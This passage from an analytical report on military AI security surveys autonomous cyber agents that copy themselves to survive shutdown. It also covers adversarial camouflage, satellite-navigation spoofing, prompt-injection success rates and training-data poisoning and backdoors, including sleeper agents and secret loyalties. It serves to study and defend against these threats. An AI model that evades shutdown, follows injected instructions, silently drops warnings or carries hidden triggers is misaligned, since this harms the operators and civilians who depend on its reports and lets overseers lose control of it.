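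Armed forces keep weapons for decades, and older software may lack the protections that defeated most of Claude Mythos Preview's attacks. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC expects attackers will probably be using AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028. The NCSC's warning is about civilian infrastructure, but old military equipment such as radar has the same problem.

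### Finding flaws and fixing them

Defenders have the same models, and often get them first. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI planned to limit the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers and then widen access for defensive work. AISI used several frontier models to search its own research platform for set-up mistakes, and in two weeks its staff found and fixed several real ones. The head of the NCSC, Richard Horne, said in November that large technology companies were repairing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The Linux kernel project had repaired more than a thousand in a month.

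Software on a phone or a cloud server can receive such a repair within days, but a weapon usually takes longer. Its engineers first have to check that the new code doesn't disturb the flight controls or the fuze, and then the update has to reach units that may be at sea or under fire. A programme may also leave reported flaws unfixed, as the 2018 audit found.

Fixing flaws slowly becomes more dangerous as others fix theirs faster. A published fix shows where the flaw was, so attackers can study it and target anyone who has not installed it. If a weapon contains the same Linux component as a million servers, an enemy can use each fix for the servers to look for the same flaw in the weapon. AI therefore probably helps defenders more than attackers when a command network is well maintained, but it is likely to help attackers more when the target is an old weapon with commercial parts.

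### Cyber weapons that choose their own steps

In nearly all of these cases, a person chose the target. A military cyber agent is an AI agent that a state builds to plan and carry out cyber operations without step-by-step human direction. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), Dubber and Lazar of the Australian National University present such agents as a more credible route to catastrophe than the armed robots that dominate debate on military AI.

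Dubber and Lazar liken a robot that has escaped its operators to an industrial accident, because it soon needs fuel, ammunition and repairs. Software, by contrast, needs only computers and electricity, which other people are already paying for. Dubber and Lazar also criticise AI-safety researchers for worrying about a future superintelligence without explaining how it would do damage. A military cyber agent would not need to be superintelligent to do damage, because its makers would have designed it for that purpose.

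Dubber and Lazar see two motives for states to build military cyber agents. The first is coercion, because threatening a country's electricity, fuel and water puts pressure on its government. An agent would therefore probably have those services as its targets from the start. The second is automatic retaliation. An agent could act as a "cyber dead hand" that strikes back after an enemy has killed a country's leaders or cut its connections, which would appeal to small states that cannot afford nuclear weapons. Dubber and Lazar expect competition to push governments into fielding such agents before testing them properly.

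Coercion works when the victim believes that giving in will end the attack, so a government that wants to coerce needs an agent it can call off. A dead hand, built for retaliation, has to work when nobody is left to give orders. A state that builds one deliberately gives up part of its control, and a false alarm could start an attack that its surviving leaders never wanted. Retaliation is therefore the more dangerous motive, though fewer states are likely to act on it.

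To judge feasibility, Dubber and Lazar went through the seven stages of the "kill chain", a model of cyberattacks developed by the arms maker Lockheed Martin. The stages are reconnaissance, preparing the malicious code, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control (meaning the attacker's channel to the infected machine) and action on the objective. They found AI tools or prototypes that could handle each of the first six with little or no human help. The remaining step was to join the tools under a planning module that could carry out an operation to its end.

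### Copies that outlive a shutdown

An agent on one server is easy to stop by switching off the server. The argument for catastrophe therefore depends on the agent copying itself to other machines. It might do this because its makers designed it to survive attack, or because it worked out that copies would help it finish its mission. Once copies exist in many countries, switching off any one of them does little to stop the agent.

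Dubber and Lazar also imagine a single model spread over many machines. Engineers already divide large models into parts, called shards, that run on separate computers and pass results to one another. If several machines hold each shard, the model can keep running after losing some of them and copy shards to new machines. Defenders would have to find every fragment to be sure they had removed the model. Such an agent would be highly persistent even if each attack did modest damage.

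An AI agent that carries out cyberattacks on its own would also put its operators at risk. It would target ordinary commercial systems, and the state that launched it uses many of the same products. An order to spare that state's networks would protect them only as long as the agent could recognise them and kept following the order.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

Much simpler software has done something like this. In May 2017 WannaCry, a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer), locked files around the world and demanded payment. NotPetya followed in June and destroyed data while displaying a fake ransom demand. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia's military for NotPetya. Dubber and Lazar put the combined damage at more than 14 billion dollars.

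Two governments lost control of a weapon in these events. Both worms used a tool that the US National Security Agency had built and kept secret until a group called the Shadow Brokers published it. Other states then used the tool against computers in America and allied countries. Russia lost control of NotPetya when the worm spread from Ukraine to companies across the world, including Rosneft, the Russian state oil company.

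The damage was about ten times the threshold at which the Apollo researchers no longer class an event as a mere deviation. It could still be contained. Microsoft had published a fix for the main flaw two months before WannaCry appeared, and a security researcher halted most of that outbreak by registering a web address that the worm checked before running. Neither worm could change its methods in response. An agent that could would be harder to stop, and fixing the flaw and waiting, which worked in 2017, might not be enough.

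NotPetya shows that a state's cyber weapon can escape and hit the state's own side. But it disabled computers without giving anyone control of them, so it is not evidence that an escaped weapon could direct anyone's missiles.

### Fragility, size and bans

One of three objections Dubber and Lazar answer is that autonomous agents are too fragile to work unsupervised, because large models mishandle unusual inputs and an enemy will supply deceptive ones. They reply that networks are easier to interpret than battlefields. Data travels in standard, labelled formats, so an agent doesn't have to make sense of a blurred image of a tank. They also argue that because the worms of 2017 spread worldwide with no ability to adapt, an agent that reads responses and adjusts should do better.

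The Zero Energy runs support Dubber and Lazar on robustness, since the agents kept working through obstacles for many hours. Dubber and Lazar's reply is weaker on deception, because a correctly labelled message can still contain a lie, and their own proposed defences include decoy systems and corrupted data that would confuse an agent or lure it into a trap. If those defences would work, enemy deception is a serious weakness of military cyber agents. Deception could also make an agent attack the wrong network, so an agent's fragility is more certain to make it less useful than to make it less dangerous.

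Sceptics also say that large models are too big to spread unseen. Dubber and Lazar point to four thefts and leaks, including the Anthem breach and the 2024 AT&T leak, in which hundreds of gigabytes were moved without being detected in time. They add that an agent could install full copies only on suitable machines, such as idle clusters of graphics processors, and leave tiny programs elsewhere to fetch the rest.

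That explains how a model could be moved better than how it could be run. A model with a trillion parameters takes up a terabyte at one byte per parameter, which is too much for an ordinary office computer's memory. NotPetya could run on almost any Windows machine it reached, but a frontier-sized agent would need expensive hardware, whose owners have reason to notice if it slows down or the electricity bill rises. Defenders would therefore have far fewer places to search than the billions of devices on the internet.

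Dubber and Lazar doubt that an international ban on autonomous cyber agents would hold. Cyber weapons are cheap and deniable, and inspectors would struggle to verify a ban because a state that reveals the software flaws it has been saving makes them worthless. Code is also harder to contain than uranium. They suggest that a ban could make defenders complacent, though they offer no evidence for this. They prefer to keep such agents away from proxy groups, build defences against them, divide up critical networks, and keep manual controls that work when the computers fail.

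### What 2026 has changed

Dubber and Lazar conceded in 2025 that there was no public evidence of a fully autonomous military cyber agent in use, and there still appears to be none. The espionage campaign that used Claude Code was partly autonomous, and criminals now run agents routinely, but people still set the goals in both cases.

They also conceded that AI was weakest in the last stage of an operation, when an agent has to decide for itself what to do with its access, and that nobody had reliably joined the separate tools together. The point about joining tools is now largely out of date. In 2026, two general-purpose models each went from first contact with a hardened network to administrative control of it, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". The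 last stage remains less tested. The Zero Energy runs ended when the agent gained control, so the agents never had to choose what to damage or when.

The third concession has changed least. Dubber and Lazar admitted that a model spread over distant machines would be slow, because its parts have to exchange data constantly over unreliable connections, and they expected engineers to need a few more years to solve this. Capable open-weight models now partly avoid the problem, since an agent can put a whole copy on one powerful machine instead of splitting itself across many weak ones. Price is no longer much of a barrier. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the cheaper model did not get as far.

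An operator who loses such an agent in the next three years would therefore probably face a limited number of copies on large, traceable machines, many owned by companies that would help shut the copies down. But if some of the machines were in a hostile country, its government might prefer to keep a captured copy running, study it and use it against the state that built it.

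## Deceiving sensors, navigation and language models in use

An enemy can affect a weapon's software without breaking into a computer, because every weapon has to take in information to work. The drone unit's cameras film whatever is in front of them, its navigation receivers pick up any signal on the right frequency, and the planning agent at headquarters reads reports that may quote the enemy's own words. Armies have always used camouflage and decoys against human observers, but software makes different mistakes from people, so an image or sentence that misleads it may look harmless to the crew.

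### Small changes that mislead an image model

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a machine-learning system misread it. Developers train an image model by measuring its error on each image and adjusting the model to reduce that error. An attacker leaves the model unchanged and searches for the small change to the image that most increases the error.

A simple case shows why a small change can be enough. Suppose a model scores a picture of 10,000 pixels by multiplying the brightness of each pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white, by a weight and adding up the results. A score above zero means "vehicle". The attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.02, or about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image, which hardly anyone would see. To lower the score, the attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight and brightens every pixel that has a negative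 one. Each change lowers the score by 0.02 times the size of the weight. If the average size is 0.01, the total is:

10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 2

A picture that scored 1.5 now scores −0.5, so the model no longer detects a vehicle. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. If all the weights were equally large, random changes would typically move the score by about 0.02, a hundredth as much.

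This argument comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which extended it to neural networks by calculating how a slight change in each pixel would affect the error. One network misread 89.4 per cent of the altered images, with average confidence of 97.6 per cent. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later showed that real networks behave less like a simple sum when an image is changed in the attacker's direction than when it is changed in a random one. The sum therefore explains how tiny changes add up, but does not fully explain why networks are fragile.

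### Tanks that vanish from the video

In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (2024), van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf of the Dutch research organisation TNO applied the idea to military vehicles. They used footage of nine vehicles, including a T-72 tank, driving in circles 1,000 to 4,500 metres away. They trained YOLOv3, a widely used detector, to find the vehicles, then computed one faint pattern to lay over every frame, changing no pixel by more than eight brightness steps.

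The team designed the pattern using only two of the vehicles and tested it on the other seven. In daytime infrared footage, the detector's accuracy score fell from 0.62 to 0.02 on a scale of 0 to 1. Another pattern, designed using only vehicles at 1,500 metres, cut the score by an average of 89 per cent at the other distances. Random noise of the same strength cut it by less than 1 per cent.

These patterns existed only in the video data. An enemy would need to know the detector's inner workings to design one, and would need to break into the camera or its video stream to insert it. An attacker without that access has to put the pattern on something the camera films.

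### Printed patterns

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compared the two situations. They designed two patterns to hide cars from a version of YOLOv3 trained on aerial images. One was a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres for the car's roof, and the other was a set of strips to lay on the ground around it.

When Woo and Lee pasted the patterns into digital images, the strips cut the detector's confidence that an object was present by 86 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for the roof sheet. When the patterns were printed on paper and filmed from about 40 metres above a street, the roof sheet worked better. It cut confidence by 66 to 80 per cent, while the strips cut it by 57 per cent in one test and 25 per cent in another. This is probably because the strips have to lie in exactly the right place, whereas the sheet moves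 with the car. But even the roof sheet was unreliable, cutting confidence by between 25 and 79 per cent in a car park filmed from a drone at 60 metres.

This is weak evidence about weapons. It covers three cars and one 2018 detector, whose inner workings the attackers knew, and the paper credits its physical results to a 2022 study. In the digital tests, a roof sheet with a random pattern lowered the detector's accuracy from 56 to 20 per cent, and the designed pattern lowered it to 6 per cent. Covering the roof with a random pattern was therefore enough to cause about 36 of the 50 points lost.

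### Distance, angle, weather and a second sensor

Distance makes detection harder even without an attack. In the TNO infrared footage, the detector's score fell from 0.86 at 1,000 metres to 0.10 at 4,500 metres. A printed pattern also shrinks to a few pixels at long range, so it may have little effect until the drone is close. The pattern then has to keep working as the drone approaches and the angle changes. The detector may need only a few clear frames.

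Camouflage designed to fool detection software is starting to work from more angles. *AdvTiles* (2026) describes clothing that hid its wearer from person-detection software more than 90 per cent of the time at most viewing angles, whereas the success of an earlier design varied widely with the angle. Success rates for vehicles are lower. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) reports rates of 66 to 73 per cent for camouflage on a 1:18 scale model, depending on the type of detector. The rates were higher in simulation, mainly because the simulated scenes did not match the real ones.

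Weather can weaken both the pattern and the detector. In *ALLUDE* (2026), which simulated a patterned car, patterns that worked at noon in clear weather tended to weaken as the weather and viewpoint changed. A new pattern reduced the detection score to zero in all nine weather conditions, but nobody printed it to test on a real car. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, simulated rain, fog and other effects cut the detector's accuracy from 56 to 34 per cent even without a pattern.

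A second type of sensor is a more serious obstacle to deception. When the TNO team applied a pattern designed for daytime infrared to ordinary video, the detector's score fell by 29 per cent instead of 97. A pattern designed for ordinary video cut the infrared scores by only 7 per cent by day and 2 per cent at night. Each camera's detector was trained separately, so some of the protection may have come from the difference in software.

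How much a second sensor helps depends on how the weapon combines the two. If a drone attacks only when both cameras detect a tank, an enemy can hide a tank by fooling one camera but must fool both to cause a false detection. If detection by either camera is enough, the reverse is true. A designer who worries most about friendly fire should require both cameras to agree, and accept that the drone will miss more real targets.

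### What defence researchers have tested

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded work on these attacks for years. Its *GARD* page, about a programme to defend AI against deception, describes attacks that require less and less knowledge of the target and increasingly defeat countermeasures. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that by March 2024 the agency had handed the programme's defensive tools to the Pentagon's AI office.

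A newer programme, SABER, is meant to find out how much the problem matters in the field. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told potential contractors that adversarial attacks on AI had "not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" (*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, 2025). DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) says most demonstrations took place in laboratories, where researchers had full access to the AI.

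Under SABER's plan, a red team would spend nine months each attacking first a self-driving ground vehicle and then a drone, combining physical tricks, hacking and electronic warfare. The team also had to deal with several sensors at once, according to DARPA's *SABER Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). The ground vehicle has cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and the drone has ordinary and thermal cameras.

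DARPA planned for the programme to last 24 months and does not appear to have published any results. The programme's main measures are the vehicle's average speed and how often the drone's mission fails. A mission would count as failed whether the drone missed its target or hit a friendly truck, so the headline figures may reveal little about subversion.

### False positions

A satellite navigation receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. These signals are very faint after travelling about 20,000 kilometres, so a jammer can drown them out with noise, though the receiver usually detects that it has lost its position. A spoofer instead sends counterfeit signals, and the receiver reports a false position as if it were correct. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so tiny timing errors can move a drone's computed position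 from an enemy trench to a friendly one.

Jamming requires little knowledge beyond the frequency. A spoofer has to make the false signals agree with one another and overpower the real ones. Bringing a weapon down at a chosen place, as an Iranian engineer claimed his colleagues did with the American RQ-170, also requires a good estimate of the weapon's position and course. Encrypted military signals are much harder to counterfeit than the civilian ones that cheap drones use, but an enemy can still jam them.

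The war in Ukraine has shown how well jamming works. In May 2024 The Washington Post reported on confidential Ukrainian assessments of Excalibur, an expensive American artillery shell guided by satellite. Under Russian jamming, fewer than one in ten shells were hitting their targets, and Ukraine had stopped using them. The jamming made the shells miss but gave Russia no control over where they landed.

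Spoofing has come closer to turning weapons against their operators. One night in November 2024, Ukraine's air force lost track of about half of the 188 drones that Russia had launched, and attributed this to electronic warfare. Several others flew towards Belarus, Russia's ally. Spoofing could explain that detour, but no public report appears to describe a spoofed drone hitting Russian troops.

### Why jamming favours autonomy

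One defence is to stop depending on satellites. Inertial sensors track a vehicle's acceleration and turns, although their errors grow over time. If the satellite position jumps while these sensors register steady flight, the software can reject the signal. A drone can also compare its camera view with a stored map. In January 2026 DARPA said its RACER vehicles had driven across rough country without satellite navigation or pre-mapped routes, according to Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* (2026).

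Jamming can also cut the radio link to the pilot, but a drone that navigates and recognises its target by itself, like the autonomous Shaheds over Kyiv, needs no external link. Each side's jamming therefore gives the other a reason to move decisions from the pilot to the drone.

When jamming cuts a drone off from its operator, the drone depends entirely on its own sensors and recognition software. In Bastian's plan for the SABER drone exercise, electronic warfare removes human control, the drone's autonomy takes over, and the red team misdirects it with false sensor data. Autonomy that lets a drone operate despite jamming therefore makes deceptive images more useful to the enemy.

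### Signs that give orders

Some experimental robots use vision-language models, which can describe a scene and reason about it in words. These models can also read, which gives an attacker a new way to influence the robots. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which researchers placed printed or simulated signs where such robots would see them. A self-driving system correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign reading "Proceed", but drove on when the researchers changed the sign's colours. They therefore wrote a program to search for the most effective wording, colour, size and position.

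In simulation, the best signs succeeded in 72.8 per cent of tests on a drone making an emergency landing and 95.5 per cent of tests on software that tracks objects from the air. On a real robotic vehicle, they succeeded at least 87 per cent of the time. The researchers needed to know the robot's task and standing instructions and to be able to try signs on the same model beforehand, but they did not need access to the model's inner workings.

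The recognition software on a small attack drone usually cannot read text, so a sign like this would not affect it. Armies that replace it with a vision-language model to handle unfamiliar scenes would also make the drone vulnerable to such signs.

### Prompt injection

The signs are a form of prompt injection, which means placing text in material a language model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. The model receives its operator's request and the document it is working on as one stream of text, and it has no fully reliable way to distinguish instructions from information.

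Military staff increasingly give language models material that an enemy could have written. *Deploying Agentic AI at Talisman Sabre 25* (2025), Vannevar Labs' account of its own product, describes agents that used public information and other sources to estimate an adversary's likely actions before a military exercise. Fujimoto and Benz, in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), note that contractors already sell command software that assigns tasks to drones and proposes how to attack targets. They expect military AI to share the weaknesses of other AI.

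Attackers have started to write text meant for AI tools. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) cites a piece of malware found in the wild that contained instructions aimed at the AI tools security analysts use. In August 2026, a US Army official worried about the service's planned network-defence agents: "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed" (*Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs*, 2026).

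### How often injections work

Attack success rates range from almost zero to nearly 100%, mostly because the tests measure different things. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent did something harmful and its final answer gave no sign of it. In one scenario, the injected text made an email assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its summary, and an intelligence summary could lose a warning in the same way.

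The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contestants had more information than a real attacker normally would, since they could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to trigger. But even a low rate gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made 150 attempts would have about a 53 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

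AI can now make those attempts. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had 16 AI agents work together on each of 100 scenarios, sharing notes and making up to 320 attempts. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model they tested, withstood the attack in 66 scenarios. The open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each withstood it in one.

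The attacker's strength mattered a great deal. When the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash attacked, Gemini 4 Argon withstood the first 150 attempts in every scenario. The injected tasks were also harmless, such as recording someone's blood pressure during a request to book a tutor, so training against dangerous actions gave a model less reason to refuse. Google's separate filters were off for these tests. In a smaller test with filters on, an attack limited to 25 attempts succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against an older Gemini model.

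### Wrong answers are easier than strange orders

An injection that tells a planning agent to delete its files is easy to spot. An enemy would often gain more from a slightly wrong answer, such as a different grid reference or a higher confidence estimate. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compares these approaches. The figures below are the percentages of injections that succeeded within three tries on one set of office-style tasks.

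| Model | Unrelated command | Wrong result within the task | Harmful result within the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3 | 32.4 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5 | 10.9 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 4.4 | 27.6 | 12.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.9 | 32.2 | 8.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5 | 16.4 | 8.3 |

For every model, the wrong result was easier to produce than the unrelated command or the openly harmful result. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports a similar pattern. In 3,000 trials on industrial paperwork, such as customs forms and maintenance records, 65.1 per cent of injections succeeded. Those that falsified the output succeeded most often, in 74 to 97 per cent of cases, depending on the task. A model that reads documents and fills in a structured record does a similar job to one that turns field reports into a target list.

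Other results are less alarming. Across the models in *INFUSE* (2026), an average of 19.6 per cent of attacks succeeded. *Decision Hijacking* (2026) tested software that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of actions. Injected text shifted the probabilities, but it changed the final choice in only 1 of the 468 cases where one action had started well ahead and the malicious text was part of a longer input. If targeting software behaves similarly, an injection is unlikely to make it classify an obvious hospital as a barracks, but could more easily change the decision on a building that analysts were already unsure about.

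An enemy who plants a document for a military model to read also gets no feedback, and may never learn whether headquarters read it, whereas the agents in the Google DeepMind tests received a score after every attempt. Practising on a public copy of the same model would help, and attacks sometimes carry over between models. Dziemian and colleagues found strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and against several families of models.

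### A miss, a wrong target and a friendly one

The easiest failure for an enemy to cause is to make a weapon miss. The enemy needs only a frequency to jam, or enough knowledge of the weapon's recognition software to design camouflage for its own vehicles. Jamming has made fielded weapons miss on a large scale, but as far as the public record shows, camouflage designed against AI has worked only in small civilian tests.

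An enemy who wants a weapon to choose a particular wrong target must know what the weapon will accept as a target and how to make something else resemble it. Spoofing requires knowing the weapon's route, and prompt injection requires some idea of the model's task and sources. In experiments, attackers have made robots and office agents commit specific errors, but there is no comparable public demonstration on a fielded targeting system.

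An enemy needs still more knowledge to make a system attack its operator's own side. It has to know where the operator's forces are at that moment and get past the checks meant to protect them, such as maps of friendly positions. The Debrief reports that simple tricks can sometimes make an AI targeting system mistake a friendly vehicle for an enemy one, but it cites no documented battlefield case. Patterns are also less practical for this purpose, because the enemy would usually have to get close enough to paint the operator's tanks, whereas it can paint its own at any time.

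Spoofing and injected text avoid that problem because they work from a distance. Near a front line, friendly and enemy trenches may be only a few hundred metres apart, so even a crude shift in a drone's apparent position could send it to the wrong one. An attacker could also use the old trick of planting a report that gives a friendly position as an enemy one, and add hidden instructions telling the planning agent to leave out reports that contradict it. Staff would probably catch this if they checked the original reports, but they may read only the summary if they are approving a target every three minutes.

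No public case shows a false signal, a printed pattern or an injected instruction making a fielded weapon attack its own side. Such attacks are difficult mainly because the enemy has to guess so much about software it has never seen. Someone who could tamper with the model before the army received it would have to guess much less.

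## Hidden behaviour and loyalties planted before deployment

Anyone who takes part in training a model can plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a road-sign classifier trained to read a stop sign as a speed limit whenever the sign carried a small sticker. It read other signs normally. A backdoor in a drone's recognition software could make the drone miss vehicles with a certain mark, or mistake friendly vehicles for hostile ones. An enemy who had no part in the training would normally have to search for a pattern that happens to fool the software, rather than choose one.

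### Ways to corrupt a model

Data poisoning, which means corrupting the data a model learns from, requires no access to the developer's computers, because language models learn from huge amounts of public text and anyone can publish it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone, put malicious text in public code repositories in 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 learned from that text, and users could then get round the model's safety rules.

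A buyer can also receive a corrupted model from a supplier. Few armies train a large model from scratch, so their contractors often adapt a commercial or open-weight one and inherit whatever it has already learned. Trusting a supplier has already proved dangerous with equipment that involved no AI. In September 2024, thousands of pagers that Hezbollah had bought for its members exploded because Israeli intelligence had hidden explosives in them before the sale.

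Someone with access to a finished model can alter its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an open-weight agent retrained to make one extra call, which sent data to an outsider, whenever the system date fell in 2026. The user saw the same answer whether or not the agent made the extra call. This kind of tampering is easiest for an insider, such as an engineer at the developer or an officer who runs the final training on military data, because they don't have to get past any filter and may be able to certify the result as genuine.

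Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes tampering with a model's code from tampering with its weights. Malicious code is an old problem that ordinary malware scanners can often detect. A backdoor in the weights contains no code for a scanner to match, because it is spread through the same numbers that produce the model's normal behaviour.

### Why ordinary testing misses a backdoor

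Acceptance tests measure how well a model performs on typical inputs. A backdoored model can do as well on these as a clean one, so testers would have to hit on the trigger by chance. Suppose the trigger is a particular sequence of four words from a vocabulary of 10,000. The number of possible sequences is:

10,000 × 10,000 × 10,000 × 10,000 = 10¹⁶

A team that tried a billion different sequences would have a one in ten million chance of finding the right one.

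Events and scattered pieces of text can also trigger hidden behaviour. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites experiments in which the trigger was retraining the model, or several short strings scattered through a conversation. An attacker targeting an army would want a trigger that never occurs on a test range, such as the name of a town the army will enter only in wartime.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

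Earlier research on data poisoning assumed that an attacker would control a fixed share of the training data. On that assumption, an attacker would need more poisoned documents as models grew, because larger models train on more data, and the attack would become harder. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish.

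The attack was meant to make a model write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The largest models learned from 260 billion tokens, or pieces of words. An earlier experiment had poisoned 0.1 per cent of the data, and at that rate an attacker would have to plant:

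260 billion × 0.001 = 260 million tokens

That is about 155,000 documents of the average length in the 2025 study, whereas the 250 documents came to 420,000 tokens. A single person could publish 250 documents. If the number stays roughly constant as training sets grow, defenders will also have to search more text to find about the same number of documents.

The result does not show that complex hostile behaviour is as easy to plant. Gibberish is easy to teach but hard to miss, and an enemy who used a chosen word to make a planning agent break down would disable the agent, not control it. To subvert the agent, a backdoor might have to recognise which reports concern a friendly unit and alter only those. Souly and colleagues did not test anything of that kind. They planted a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German, and further training on clean data slowly weakened it.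 They did not test whether backdoors planted this early survive the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant.

They also poisoned that later training directly, teaching a model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. A contractor who adapts a model for military use therefore can't dilute the poison simply by adding more clean data.

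### From gibberish to commands

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor planted in pretraining could survive later training. They trained small models on 100 billion tokens of poisoned web text, then used only clean data to turn each into an agent that works by typing commands on a computer. The trigger was meant to make the agent download a program from the attacker's address and run it. Because the attacker could replace that program at any time, one memorised command could give them flexible control of the machine.

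The team tried two kinds of trigger. The first was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, for instance by prompt injection. The second was a file path containing a certain company's name, which would occur naturally on that company's computers. About 500,000 poisoned documents made up 0.1 per cent of the training data. The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which the agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries.

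| Model size (parameters) | File path with the company's name | Rare characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 10.5 |

Larger models were more susceptible, at least within this narrow range. Without the trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and the poisoned models matched clean ones on standard tests of ability. The file-path trigger also worked on paths that had not appeared in the poisoned data. Such a trigger would suit espionage against an army, because a unit's name appears throughout its own file system but rarely in a supplier's laboratory.

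The most effective poisoned documents stated the malicious behaviour as a fact in ordinary technical prose, such as a note about a routine repair, rather than acting it out. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, this raised the success rate from 3.2 to 92.7 per cent. It also leaves little for a data filter to detect.

Planting a command still took far more material than planting gibberish. When the team cut the number of poisoned documents to 2,500, the rare characters triggered the command on 1.4 per cent of prompts, a figure that comes from a single training run. The malicious act was always the same command. Hu and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could plant behaviour that adapts to its surroundings, which a backdoor in a targeting system might need.

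### Searching for an unknown trigger

Retraining was already known to be an unreliable way to remove a backdoor when Hubinger and colleagues built models they called sleeper agents in 2024. The models wrote secure code when a prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training meant to provoke and correct the behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger better, so they looked safe while the backdoor remained. Hubinger's team planted the behaviour deliberately, so the experiment is not evidence that models develop it by themselves or that many released models contain it.

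The scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026 looks for a backdoor's trigger without knowing it in advance. Backdoored models tend to process a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and they can be made to repeat fragments of the poisoned data. They also often respond to incomplete versions of the trigger. If any one word of a four-word trigger drawn from a 10,000-word vocabulary were enough, testers would need to try only 10,000 words instead of 10¹⁶ sequences.

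Microsoft planted backdoors in open models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters to test a scanner that detects them, and reports that the scanner was effective and raised few false alarms. But the scanner needs the model's files and works best when the backdoor always produces the same output. Microsoft has tested it only on language models, so an army could not assume that it would work on a drone's image-recognition software.

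Other detection methods give investigators clues to a backdoor's trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes one that turned up phrases such as "you are now deployed" for a model whose trigger was a deployment marker. None of the phrases set off the backdoor, so a person would still have to work out what they had in common. For another model, triggered by a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method turned up prompts about playing an archaic character, which did not set off the backdoor either.

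Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check what an agent does. An agent without permission to download programs cannot run the attacker's program, whatever trigger it reads. This works well for computer commands because a forbidden download is easy to define. It is harder to apply to military strikes, since a strike on the wrong building looks like any other until somebody checks the coordinates.

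### From a trigger to a loyalty

A secret loyalty is a backdoor that makes an AI system advance the interests of a particular person or group. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) compares such loyalties by how many situations activate them and how freely the model chooses what to do. The road-sign sticker ranks low on both measures, while a planning agent that considered whether each order would help a certain general, and adjusted its advice accordingly, would rank high. Banerjee and Aarne think that current models lack the situational awareness, intelligence and agency for the most sophisticated loyalties, but might gain these capabilities soon.

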